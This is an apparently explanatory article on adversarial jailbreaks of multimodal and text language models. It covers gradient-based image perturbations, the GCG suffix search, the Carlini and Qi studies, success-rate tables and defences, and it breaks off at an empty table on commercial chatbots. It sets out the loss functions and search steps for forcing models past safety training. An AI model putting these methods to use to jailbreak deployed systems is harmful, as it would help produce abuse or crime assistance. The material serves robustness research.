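# Unimodal Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Language Models: Perturbing an Image or a Text to Bypass Safety Training

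## How multimodal models read images and text, and what a perturbation changes

A multimodal language model takes images together with text and answers in text. Chat assistants that describe a photograph or explain a chart are multimodal models, and some also accept audio and video. Safety training teaches these models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply anyway.

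People wrote the early jailbreaks by hand, using role-play and misdirection. In an adversarial attack, a computer searches for the jailbreak instead. An optimiser or a random search alters an image or a text little by little, keeping the changes that bring the model closer to complying. The accumulated change is the perturbation, and the attack is unimodal if only the image or only the text is perturbed. The result can look like a slightly grainy photograph, or like an ordinary request followed by nonsense characters.

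The first such attacks on multimodal models date from June 2023, and researchers have since worked mostly on images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 studies of attacks of all kinds and the weaknesses behind them. Of these studies, 58 involve images or video and 7 use no visual input. Researchers have focused on images largely because of how a language model takes in a picture.

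### From pixels and characters to one sequence of vectors

A language model computes with vectors, which are lists of numbers. A tokeniser cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary), and the model looks up each token's vector in an embedding table. The model passes these vectors through its layers and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

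A picture starts as a grid of pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, rather than as tokens from a vocabulary. A separate network, the visual encoder, cuts the grid into small square patches and computes a vector for each one. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 14 by 14, gives 256 vectors. The most popular encoders are CLIP, SigLIP and InternViT, according to the survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026). CLIP and SigLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so that a picture and a fitting description end up with similar vectors.

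These vectors do not yet fit the language model, which needs vectors of its own length, laid out in its own way. A small trained layer, the connector, converts them. One recent system gives an idea of the proportions. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model of 743 billion parameters, and trained nothing but a connector of 50 million parameters between them. The whole arrangement fits in one line:

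p(a | x, q) = f([P(E(x)); emb(q)])

Here x is the image, q is the question, and a is the answer. E is the encoder, P is the connector, emb is the embedding table, and f is the language model. The semicolon joins two sequences end to end. The language model processes the converted patches "exactly as if they were token embeddings".

In *Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) built the open model LLaVA, whose connector is a single matrix W. It converts the image encoder's features Z into language-model inputs H = W·Z. They first trained W alone on 595,000 captioned images, which they likened to training a "compatible visual tokenizer". Then they trained W and the language model together on 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning exercises about pictures.

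Designs vary. Most developers now update the encoder and the language model together instead of leaving either frozen, as Lee and colleagues point out. For example, *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes a training stage for Qwen 2.5 VL in which all three parts change, though the patch vectors still enter the context like those of any other token. Flamingo feeds image information in through extra attention layers, and BLIP-2 extracts it with a fixed set of learned queries. Emu3 differs more, because it converts pictures into discrete image tokens before the main network receives them, as Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024) explain in *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*.

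Image vectors and text vectors share a sequence but start out very different. In GLM-5.2, Lee and colleagues found that the average image vector and the average text vector had a cosine of 0.02 at the input, making them almost perpendicular. The cosine rose to 0.46 by layer 12 and to 0.91 by layer 77. The language model therefore accepts inputs quite unlike its usual ones and gradually merges them with the rest. This matters for attacks because an uploaded image can produce a far wider range of vectors than typed text, which is limited to those in the embedding table.

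### What safety training does to the output

According to *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023), instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) were the two dominant methods of safety training in 2023. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on instructions paired with the answers they want. In RLHF, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to give answers that this second model scores highly.

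Both methods act on the probability of the next token. After safety training, a harmful request leads to a high probability for words that open a refusal and a low one for words that open a compliant answer. But low is not zero, and the model still assigns some probability to every continuation. The probability of a whole answer y is a product over its tokens:

p(y | x, q) = p(y₁ | x, q) · p(y₂ | x, q, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, q, y₁, y₂) · …

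The image x appears in every factor, and in the usual designs every operation between the pixels and this product is differentiable. Anyone who has the model's weights can therefore compute how a slight change in any pixel would affect the probability of any chosen answer. Developers use the same calculation, backpropagation, to adjust the weights during training. An attacker uses it to adjust the image while keeping the weights fixed.

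### Budgets, and how small changes add up

Write the original image as x and the perturbation as δ, so that the model receives x + δ. Attackers usually limit δ with a budget ε:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The symbol on the left stands for the largest change to any single pixel value. Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 16/255 lets every value move by up to 16 steps, about 6% of the full range. Alternatives include an ℓ2 limit, which caps the overall size of the change, and an ℓ0 limit, which caps the number of pixels that may change.

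The perturbation budget, ε, comes from research on image classifiers, where the goal was to fool the classifier with an image that looked ordinary to people. A jailbreaker often doesn't need to hide the change, because the person uploading the image is also the one who wants the harmful answer. Qi and colleagues therefore tested images both with and without a budget. For jailbreaks, ε is better read as a measure of how much freedom the attacker needed than as a measure of stealth.

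That earlier research began with Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who used optimisation in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to look for the smallest change that would make a classifier mislabel an image. They found one for every sample they tried; in one set, the classifier AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single gradient step and proposed an explanation for why such small changes work. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that one fixed pattern can mislead a classifier on most natural photographs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that robustness should be tested with repeated gradient steps, and trained networks to withstand them. By 2018,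 researchers had the methods that were later used to attack multimodal models.

The explanation from Goodfellow and colleagues is worth working through with numbers. Take a model that only multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. Let the average size of a weight be 0.001, so that no single pixel matters. Now shift every value by 16/255, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Every shift pushes the score the same way, and the total change is

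150,528 × 0.001 × 16/255 ≈ 9.4

If the score is the log-odds of a label, moving it from −4.7 to +4.7 raises the label's probability from about 1% to about 99%. The effect grows with the number of pixels, even though the budget stays the same.

The effect depends almost entirely on the direction of the shifts. If the 150,528 shifts had the same size but random signs, most would cancel, and with weights of equal size the score would typically move by only about 0.024, almost 400 times less. Szegedy and colleagues observed this with handwritten digits. A classifier still got 51% of the digits right under random noise so heavy that they were hardly readable, but perturbations with about a sixteenth of that spread reduced its accuracy to zero. Noise in a photograph is therefore no evidence of an attack, and a model's robustness to random noise is only weak evidence that it is safe.

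Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues claimed that they are linear enough, because designers favour components that behave almost linearly and so train easily. Their best argument was that an attack derived by assuming linearity worked. On handwritten digits, with a large budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, it made one kind of deep network misclassify 89.4% of the images.

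### One gradient step, or many

That attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. Let L(x, y) be the loss, a number that grows as the model's output departs from the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL records, for each pixel value, whether raising it would raise the loss. FGSM keeps only the sign and moves every value by the full budget:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

An attacker who wants one particular output t, and not just any error, subtracts the step instead of adding it, as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) sets out:

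x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

A gradient describes the loss only in the immediate neighbourhood of x, and a full-budget step may leave that neighbourhood. Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α and computes a fresh gradient each time:

xₖ₊₁ = Π(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Π is the projection, which moves any pixel value outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. For example, if a pixel starts at 100 and the budget is 16, the allowed range is 84 to 116. If a step raises the value to 119, the projection sets it back to 116 and the search continues. The projection also keeps values between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image. FGSM is PGD with one step.

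Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD finds the worst perturbation within a budget by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches ended in many different places but at very similar losses, which led the researchers to conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. They tested only small classifiers of digits and tiny photographs, so the result may not carry over to a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

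To apply PGD to a multimodal model, the attacker keeps the update rule but changes the loss to −log p(y* | x + δ, q), where q is the text that accompanies the image and y* is text the attacker wants the model to produce. Each step makes y* a little more probable. The target can be any text, whereas an attacker targeting a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels. A high probability for y* is only a proxy for the attacker's goal, which is to make the model comply with harmful requests in general. A search can lower the loss without producing a useful jailbreak, so researchers have to measure loss and jailbreak success separately.

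### Pixels take small steps, tokens do not

An image attack can change a pixel value from 100 to 101, but a text attack can't change a word by such a small step. Adding a little to the vector for "cat" gives a vector that matches no token in the vocabulary, so nobody can type it. A text attack therefore has to swap whole tokens. The algorithm can use the gradient to guess which swaps are promising, but the guess is often wrong because the jump from one token to another is large, so it must run the model on many candidates and keep the best. Text attacks also usually have a different kind of limit, the number of tokens the attacker can use. These tokens often form an adversarial suffix, a string that the attacker appends to the request.

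Qi and colleagues compared image and text attacks directly on MiniGPT-4, an open multimodal model in which an image takes up 32 token positions. Their text attack could choose 32 tokens freely and minimised the same loss as the image attack. It took roughly 12 times as much computation and still ended with a higher loss, even when the image had to stay within 16/255 of the original. There are also far more possible images than possible 32-token texts. They did not claim that this result is a general rule, since no theorem proves that images must be easier to attack, and a better search over tokens could narrow the gap. The contrast is also less clear for models like Emu3, which turn images into discrete tokens, so their image path includes a lookup, as the text path does.

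### Access, transfer and reach

PGD requires gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the weights and can compute the gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, as with a commercial model behind a web service. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box case, in which the attacker may have the encoder's weights but know nothing about the language model behind it. This case is common for multimodal models because many developers reuse a public encoder.

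An attacker without the target's weights can make the perturbation on an open model, called the surrogate, and then try it on the target. If it also works there, it transfers. Even in early experiments, transfer was only partial. Szegedy and colleagues perturbed images of digits until one small network misclassified all of them, but a second network that differed only in the width of its hidden layers misclassified 6.6%. Mądry and colleagues trained a network to resist attacks on small photographs. It classified 46% correctly under their strongest white-box attack, which used the network's weights, and more than 64% under black-box and transfer attacks. White-box results estimate the worst case, while transfer results are closer to what an outsider could do to a deployed product.

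In 2016 work on classifiers, a "universal" perturbation was one pattern that worked on many photographs. In work on jailbreaks, the term usually means one perturbed image, or one suffix, that works for many harmful requests on the same model. Universality is independent of transfer, so an image that works for a hundred requests on the model it was developed on can fail for all of them on another model.

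### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests with which the model complies. *Safety of Multimodal Large Language Models on Images and Texts* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways to judge compliance: human annotators, fixed rules (such as checking whether the answer contains a certain string) and automatic judges, which may be specialised toxicity classifiers or general language models. Fixed rules are faster and cheaper than human annotators, but cruder.

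An ASR also needs a baseline, the score for the same requests without the attack. A hypothetical example shows how much these two choices affect the result. A team sends 100 harmful requests to a model, first with an ordinary photograph and then with a perturbed one. A keyword rule counts every answer without an apology as a success. A human reader then checks the same answers and discards 5 from the first round and 25 from the second because they are gibberish or off topic.

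| Judge | Ordinary photograph (baseline) | Perturbed photograph (ASR) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 48% | 60% | +12 points |
| Human reader | 43% | 35% | −8 points |

The attack raises the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 points over the baseline, to 60%, so the 60% figure alone overstates its effect. By the stricter judge's scores, the model is less useful to a criminal under the attack than when given an ordinary photograph.

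In the experiments of Qi and colleagues, MiniGPT-4 produced harmful answers to requests about violence and crime 50.1% of the time with a harmless picture and no attack. With the optimised text the figure was 24.0%, which would look like a modest success if reported without the baseline. Their toxicity tests show that the measured rate also depends on the classifier. Perspective API found a toxic attribute in 53.6% of the outputs produced with one perturbed image, and Detoxify found one in 46.4%, partly because they look for somewhat different attributes. With the harmless picture, the rates were 34.8% and 29.1%. The two classifiers' results for the perturbed image therefore differed by about 7 points, but the increases they measured (18.8 and 17.3 points) differed by less than 2. Differences from a baseline are easier to compare across studies than raw rates, although they still depend on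 the requests and the model.

### What makes an attack unimodal

In most image attacks, the attacker perturbs the image and leaves the harmful request in plain words in the text. Because the model receives both, one could fairly call this an attack on two channels, and usage in the literature is inconsistent.

Qi and colleagues call their image attack "cross-modal" because changing the visual input controls behaviour in the text output. In *Survey of Adversarial Robustness in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) use "cross-modal" for attacks that perturb image and text together, and say an attack targets a "single modality" when it changes only one of them. Jain and colleagues say a jailbreak has a "unimodal surface" when it operates through one channel, as when someone speaks a harmful request to a model that accepts audio. They classify Qi and colleagues'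 attack inconsistently, discussing it under multimodal composites in the text of their survey but listing it under unimodal surfaces in one table.

An attack is unimodal if it perturbs only the image or only the text, whatever else the model receives, and joint if it perturbs both. This rule depends on what the attacker perturbs, which is easier to establish than what the model combines. The attack of Qi and colleagues is unimodal by this rule, and so is an attack that appends a suffix to a typed question about an unaltered photograph.

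## June 2023: the first perturbed images that broke safety training

Two research groups published the first image jailbreaks in June 2023. One group, mostly at Google DeepMind, asked whether models that behave well in ordinary use still do so on the worst input anyone can construct. The other, at Princeton University, studied the risks of adding vision to a safety-trained language model. Both found that optimised images could defeat safety training, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) cited both papers as evidence that multimodal models are vulnerable to white-box attacks. The groups optimised their images for different goals, so their success rates measure different things.

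### Why a failed attack proves little

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) were more interested in worst-case behaviour than in any particular attacker. Carlini explained in a later talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, that if someone deliberately trying to make a model misbehave can't succeed, the model won't misbehave by accident either.

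That inference depends on how good the attack is. In the same talk, Carlini took a published defence for image classifiers and ran its authors' own attack on it, which left the classifier at roughly 100% accuracy. The attack was searching in the wrong direction, and changing one character in the code to reverse it cut the accuracy to 5%.

Carlini and colleagues first tested attacks on text. They took harmless conversations, let the attacker insert up to 30 tokens into the user's message, and searched for tokens that would make the model's answer begin with a chosen toxic phrase. They targeted the opening because the attacker can compute its probability in a single run of the model, and because a model that begins an answer with abuse usually continues that way. They counted an attack as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in the answer.

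They tried two existing search algorithms. ARCA swaps tokens one position at a time, while GBDA adjusts a set of probabilities over tokens and then picks tokens from them. The success rates depended heavily on whether the inserted tokens came before or after the user's question:

| Model | Safety training | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
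| LLaMA | None | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | Instruction tuning | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

At least some of the low success rates must come from the weakness of the search, not from safety training. When the tokens came before the question, ARCA succeeded only 2% of the time on LLaMA, which had no safety training. When the tokens came after the question, ARCA's success rate fell from 61% on LLaMA to 8% on Vicuna, a version of LLaMA with safety training, but this drop may overstate how well safety training works.

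To find out how weak the search was, Carlini and colleagues borrowed an idea from *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022), which altered image classifiers so that every image was guaranteed to have a successful perturbation. An attack that fails on such a classifier is too weak, whatever its results elsewhere. For 11 of 13 published defences, the attack used in the original evaluation failed this test.

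The test can be run on a language model without changing the model, because brute force can find solutions in advance. Earlier text can change which token comes next. For example, GPT-2 almost always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the likely next token is a closing bracket. Carlini and colleagues placed up to a million different token sequences in front of a fixed piece of text and recorded which next tokens came up. As the target, they chose a token with a frequency of about one in a million. The attack had to find any sequence that produced this token, and the researchers already knew that at least one existed.

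ARCA solved 11.1% of these cases and GBDA solved 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, they solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The researchers expected the algorithms to do no better on models with safety training, because these tests used harmless target tokens and GPT-2, which is easier to attack than Vicuna.

The test proves that these algorithms miss solutions that exist, but it can't prove that any solutions exist for Vicuna. Carlini and colleagues needed a stronger attack to prove that, and they found one by perturbing images.

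### Forcing a chosen phrase with an image

For the image attack they kept the same goal, an answer that opens with a chosen toxic phrase, and replaced the token search with projected gradient descent on the pixels. Each search started from a picture of random noise, had no effective budget, and stopped after 500 steps or as soon as it succeeded. It succeeded every time, on all the models they tried:

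| Model | ASR | Average size of the change (ℓ2) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA Adapter | 100% | 3.91 |
| MiniGPT-4, instruction tuning | 100% | 2.51 |
| MiniGPT-4, RLHF | 100% | 2.71 |
| LLaVA | 100% | 0.86 |

The ℓ2 size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the picture measures 224 by 224, even the largest figure here, 3.91, is equivalent to changing every pixel value by less than 3 steps out of 255. The attacker could have made much larger changes but didn't need to.

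RLHF made no clear difference. The two versions of MiniGPT-4 needed changes of similar size, and the results varied so much from case to case that the small gap between them means little. LLaVA was the easiest to attack. Carlini and colleagues described it as ten times more vulnerable than the others, but by their own averages it needed a change about 3 to 4.5 times smaller. They could not explain the difference, but observed that the details of how developers connect an encoder to a language model seem to matter.

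In one sense, a rate of 100% is a total defeat of safety training, because a harmless conversation practically never leads to a chosen insult by chance. But making a model utter a phrase is easier than making it help with a crime, and for harmful requests the paper gives only examples. In one, MiniGPT-4 refused to explain how to get away with killing a neighbour when given an ordinary picture, but complied when the picture was perturbed. Its advice was poor, which Carlini and colleagues attributed to the model's lack of ability.

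The researchers conjectured from the two halves of the study that a better text search would also make models with safety training produce harmful output. The image attacks had shown that some input vectors lead to harmful answers, and the brute-force test had shown that existing text searches miss solutions. They called the idea a conjecture because an image can produce vectors that match no token, so the harmful vectors might have had no counterpart in text. Zou and colleagues confirmed the conjecture about a month later, in July 2023, when they published a text attack that, according to *Large Language Model Alignment*, combines greedy search with gradients.

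### One image for many requests

The Princeton group, Qi and colleagues, wanted a single image that an attacker could upload with any harmful request. They began with a small corpus of harmful text: 66 derogatory sentences, of which 21 were about a gender, 28 about a racial group and 17 about the human race. The sentences came from an early LLaMA model without safety training, and the researchers filtered them by hand, as they explain in the appendix to their extended version. The attack looks for the image that makes these sentences most probable:

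x′ = argmin over x̂ in B of Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | x̂)

Here yᵢ is the i-th sentence of the corpus, x̂ is a candidate image, and B is the set of images that the attacker may use. The sum runs over all 66 sentences. The formula contains no request because Qi and colleagues left the text input empty during the search. They added the harmful request only when they tested the finished image.

The 66 sentences are alternatives, so their probabilities can't add up to more than 1. The loss is lowest when each has a probability of 1/66, which gives 66 × ln 66 ≈ 277. The model would then produce sentences as if drawing them at random from the corpus. An image that made one sentence almost certain and the other 65 very unlikely would have a much higher loss. The search therefore favours images that make this kind of text more likely in general, whereas Carlini and colleagues had optimised for one particular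 opening.

Qi and colleagues took the idea from prompt tuning, in which developers optimise a model's input, without changing its weights, until the model performs a new task about as well as if they had retrained it. A few examples of the task can be enough. An adversarial image is technically a tuned prompt that passes through a visual encoder, and the 66 sentences serve as the examples. On this account, the model learns a "jailbroken mode" from them rather than the sentences themselves. The experiments fit this analogy, but they don't test whether a perturbed image and a tuned prompt work in the same way inside the model.

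The researchers made two kinds of image, both with 5,000 steps of projected gradient descent. The bounded images started from a photograph of a panda and stayed within 16/255, 32/255 or 64/255 of it. The unbounded image started from random noise and could take any valid pixel values.

Their main target was the 13-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-4, whose language model is an unmodified Vicuna. They wrote 40 harmful instructions in four categories and sampled 10 answers to each. Then they read the answers and counted how many contained the harmful content requested:

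| Input | Identity attacks | Disinformation | Violence and crime | Hostility to humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary picture (baseline) | 26.2% | 48.9% | 50.1% | 20.0% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 16/255 | 61.5% | 58.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 32/255 | 70.0% | 74.4% | 87.3% | 73.3% |
| Perturbed image, ε = 64/255 | 77.7% | 84.4% | 81.3% | 53.3% |
| Perturbed image, unbounded | 78.5% | 91.1% | 84.0% | 63.3% |
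| Optimised text, 32 tokens | 58.5% | 68.9% | 24.0% | 26.7% |

Every image raised the rate in every category. The percentages are consistent with category sizes of 13, 9, 15 and 3 instructions. With those sizes, the rate over all 40 instructions would be about 40% at baseline, 67% with the most tightly bounded image and 82% with the unbounded one.

The smaller differences in the table are less reliable. If only three instructions dealt with hostility to humanity, each percentage in that column is based on 30 answers, and the drop from 73.3% to 53.3% between the two larger budgets is a difference of six answers. The rates for violence and crime also go up and down as the budget grows. The table supports a large effect already at 16/255, with further gains from a larger budget mainly for identity attacks and disinformation.

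### Success outside the corpus

Qi and colleagues expected more identity attacks, since the corpus consisted of little else. More surprisingly, the images also made MiniGPT-4 more willing to produce conspiracy theories, medical misinformation and instructions for crimes. The corpus contained none of these, and no sentence in it answered a request. The identity attacks also spread to groups that the corpus never mentioned, including Muslims, Jews and people with disabilities.

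They looked at two instructions more closely, sampling 100 answers to each with the 16/255 image. One asked for a hateful speech against the human race, which is similar to the text in the corpus. MiniGPT-4 refused it 98% of the time with the ordinary panda and complied 83% of the time with the perturbed one. The other asked how to get away with murdering a spouse, which is unlike the text in the corpus. The model refused it 70% of the time with the ordinary panda and complied 78% of the time with the perturbed one.

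Earlier researchers had used adversarial inputs to make language models emit specific harmful text chosen in advance, which required a new search for every output. Qi and colleagues pointed out that if one image works for requests its maker never considered, the maker can post it online for people without technical knowledge to use. An image optimised on insults also weakened the model's refusals to help with murder, which suggests that the two kinds of refusal have something in common, though the experiment doesn't show what.

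Even with the unbounded image, MiniGPT-4 wrote a friendly tweet when asked to congratulate a friend on a thesis defence. This single example suggests that the image did not simply make the model hostile. By contrast, when Carlini and colleagues optimised images directly for abuse, MiniGPT-4 was asked only to describe one of them and insulted the woman it claimed to see in it.

The table's baseline is an ordinary picture, and no row covers a picture with random noise of the same strength. Such a row would separate the effect of the optimisation from the effect of showing the model something odd. Random noise affects image classifiers far less than optimised noise does, so the oddness of the image probably explains little here, but a direct comparison would have easily settled the question.

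Forty instructions are few, and the researchers judged the answers themselves. In a larger test, described in their appendix, they sent MiniGPT-4 1,000 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers from another model, and left the scoring to three automatic judges:

| Judge | Ordinary picture | Perturbed images (lowest to highest) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 9.4% | 20.7% to 24.7% |
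| Toxicity classifier (ToxiGen) | 7.8% | 19.0% to 26.1% |
| Reward model (low scores) | 36.3% | 43.7% to 56.5% |

All three judges flagged more answers with every perturbed image, but the increases, between 7 and 20 points, were smaller than those in the human evaluation. Qi and colleagues warn that automatic judges of this kind miss a good deal of harmful text, so the smaller increases may be due to the judges as much as to the prompts.

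They also used RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark of text openings that tend to elicit toxic continuations. They sampled three continuations for each of the 1,225 openings in its "challenging" subset. According to Perspective API, the share of continuations with at least one toxic attribute rose from 34.8% to as much as 67.2%. With the unbounded image, continuations that attacked someone's identity rose from 2.7% to 17.4%, while sexually explicit ones rose only from 12.2% to 14.6%. The corpus thus influenced which kinds of toxicity increased most, though the effect extended well beyond the corpus's content.

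The benchmark also provides the best evidence that the attack works on more than badly trained models. MiniGPT-4 and a second model, InstructBLIP, both use Vicuna, which learned to refuse from users' conversations with ChatGPT. Qi and colleagues also tested a harder target, a version of LLaVA that they built around LLaMA-2-Chat. Meta had trained LLaMA-2-Chat with both instruction tuning and RLHF, and the researchers considered it the open model with the strongest safety training at the time. The new model produced toxic continuations 9.2% of the time with an ordinary picture and 52.3% of the time with an image whose perturbation was bounded at 32/255, a larger increase than on either Vicuna model. Stronger training had greatly lowered the rate with ordinary pictures but had done little to limit it under attack. However, a toxic continuation is a milder failure than compliance with a dangerous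 request, and the researchers did not repeat the 40-instruction test on this model.

### The same loss with text

The last row of the human evaluation comes from the comparison of image and text attacks, in which 32 optimised tokens replaced the image's 32 vectors. The text search used the same corpus and number of steps (5,000) as the image search. It required about 12 times as much computation but lowered the loss less.

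The text was an erratic jailbreak. It more than doubled the rate of identity attacks and raised disinformation by 20 points, twice the gain from the 16/255 image. On RealToxicityPrompts it scored about the same as that image (54.8% against 53.6%). But it more than halved the rate for violence and crime, so the model refused more of these requests than it did with no attack, even though the tokens were optimised to make it more harmful. The researchers were surprised by this and offered no explanation. Over all 40 instructions, again assuming the category sizes above, the text reached about 46%, only 6 points above the baseline.

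Part of the contrast may come from the number of inputs available to each search. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values with 256 settings each, and Qi and colleagues compared this with 32 words from a dictionary of 10,000:

images: 256^150,528 ≈ 10^362,507

texts: (10^4)^32 = 10^128

With a budget of 16/255, each value has at most 33 settings, which still leaves up to about 10^228,579 images. These counts are an imperfect measure of the image search's advantage, because neither search could try more than a tiny fraction of its options, and many of the images differ too little for the encoder to produce noticeably different vectors. The counts also leave out the image search's more reliable gradient.

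Qi and colleagues had cautioned that a better text search might narrow the gap, and the brute-force test strengthens that caution. Their text search was an improved version of HotFlip, an older token-swapping method. Carlini and colleagues had left HotFlip out of their own experiments because, they said, ARCA generalises and outperforms it, yet ARCA missed almost nine out of ten solutions that were known to exist. Qi and colleagues were therefore comparing a mature image attack with one from a weak family of text attacks. Their comparison is good evidence that images were easier to attack with the tools of mid-2023, but it doesn't reliably show how safe the text input was.

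Carlini was still making a related point in the later talk, when asked whether text would be easier to defend than images. It might be, since text gives an attacker far fewer options. But having fewer possible attacks helps little if nobody can search them properly. Carlini claimed to be able to tell within two days whether a defence for an image classifier works, and knew of nobody who could do the same for a language model.

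### What the first results could not settle

The models were small and not very capable, and MiniGPT-4 had little safety training. It already complied with about 40% of harmful requests, so an attacker didn't need an elaborate attack and could simply ask again. If each answer to a request had an independent 40% chance of being harmful, five attempts would produce at least one harmful answer 92% of the time. The LLaMA-2 result is therefore more worrying than the higher rates on MiniGPT-4, even though it measures only toxicity.

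Both groups needed the models' weights, but they disagreed about how much that reduced the danger. Carlini and colleagues expected little harm in the short term, because developers of open models usually also publish the base model, which has no safety training, and an attacker could use that instead. Qi and colleagues replied, in effect, that attackers can't always choose the model. More and more companies were building products on open models, and an attacker could download the same weights, optimise an image against them and upload it to the product.

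Carlini and colleagues have the better argument about misuse on one's own computer, but Qi and colleagues have the better argument about products built on published weights, provided that the company hasn't altered the model or added a defense. Even a simple defense might help. When Qi and colleagues cleaned their images with a diffusion model before giving them to MiniGPT-4, toxicity fell back to roughly the baseline, although they had not tested the cleaning against an attacker who expected it.

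Qi and colleagues found that their images also raised toxicity on open models other than the one used to make them, but they did not test any commercial systems, whose weights are secret. As evidence that the risk extended to such systems, they pointed to OpenAI's *GPT‑4V(ision) system card*, published in September 2023, which cites their work. They wrote that OpenAI had confirmed similar threats in private tests and added protections before release.

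The Decoder's *To hack GPT-4's vision, all you need is an image* quotes an attack from OpenAI's documentation that is only loosely similar to a perturbed image. It is a screenshot of a written jailbreak, which the model reads like any other text in a picture. This typographic attack needs neither gradients nor noise. It confirms that images gave attackers a new way into a commercial model, but it is not evidence that a perturbed panda image would have worked on one.

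## July 2023 to 2025: perturbing only the text

Carlini and colleagues had found that the token searches of early 2023 missed most of the solutions known to exist, and conjectured that a better search would defeat safety training through text alone. Within weeks, Zou, Wang, Carlini and colleagues (2023) introduced such a search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG appends an adversarial suffix to the unchanged harmful request.

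Nonsense strings that work on almost any input predate GCG. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) traces them to research from 2019 and reproduces the effect on a review classifier. Adding five tokens cut the classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and adding ten cut it to 0.4%. GCG's contribution was finding such strings for models that had learned to refuse.

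### A shortlist, then an exact test

The attacker first needs a target. Zou and colleagues chose an affirmative opening, a short phrase in which the model agrees and restates the request. A bare word of agreement would be too easy to obtain, because the suffix could simply tell the model to forget the request and tell a joke. If t₁ … t_H are the tokens of the opening, q is the request and s is the suffix, the loss is

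L(s) = −log p(t₁, …, t_H | q, s)

As in the attacks of Carlini and colleagues, the loss covers only the opening of the answer.

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 allows 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 single swaps, and the only sure way to find the best one is to run the model on all of them. GCG tests a tiny fraction instead, and repeats four steps:

1. It computes a gradient over token choices. Looking up a token's vector amounts to multiplying the embedding table by a list of 32,000 numbers, with a 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The gradient with respect to this list estimates, for every token in the vocabulary, how the loss would change if that token took the position.
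2. It shortlists the 256 most promising tokens at each position, which leaves 5,120 swaps.
3. It draws 512 of these at random and runs the model on each to get the exact loss.
4. It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and starts again from the new suffix.

The gradient poorly predicts the effect of swapping a whole token, so GCG uses it only to choose which swaps to test. Over 500 steps, the search tests 256,000 of the roughly 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes.

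An older algorithm, AutoPrompt, does nearly the same thing, but it picks one position in advance and tests swaps only there. GCG lets all 20 positions compete. Zou and colleagues gave both algorithms the same number of tests per step and compared them on two tasks. In one, the model had to output an exact harmful string. In the other, they optimised a single suffix on 25 requests and tried it on 100 new ones:

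| Search | Vicuna, exact string | Vicuna, new requests | LLaMA-2-Chat, exact string | LLaMA-2-Chat, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 98% | 3% | 35% |
| GCG | 88% | 98% | 57% | 84% |

GBDA, one of the two searches that had not worked for Carlini and colleagues, failed again, so the models had not become easier to attack. GCG's success is further evidence that Qi and colleagues had compared their images with a weak text search.

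GCG took a lot of computing time. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reports that each step took more than 80 seconds on two A100 processors, or about 12 hours for 500 steps.

### Suffixes on commercial chatbots

The surprise was that some suffixes also worked on models whose weights nobody outside the companies had. Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on open models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, then sent 388 new requests to five commercial models:

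| Input | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
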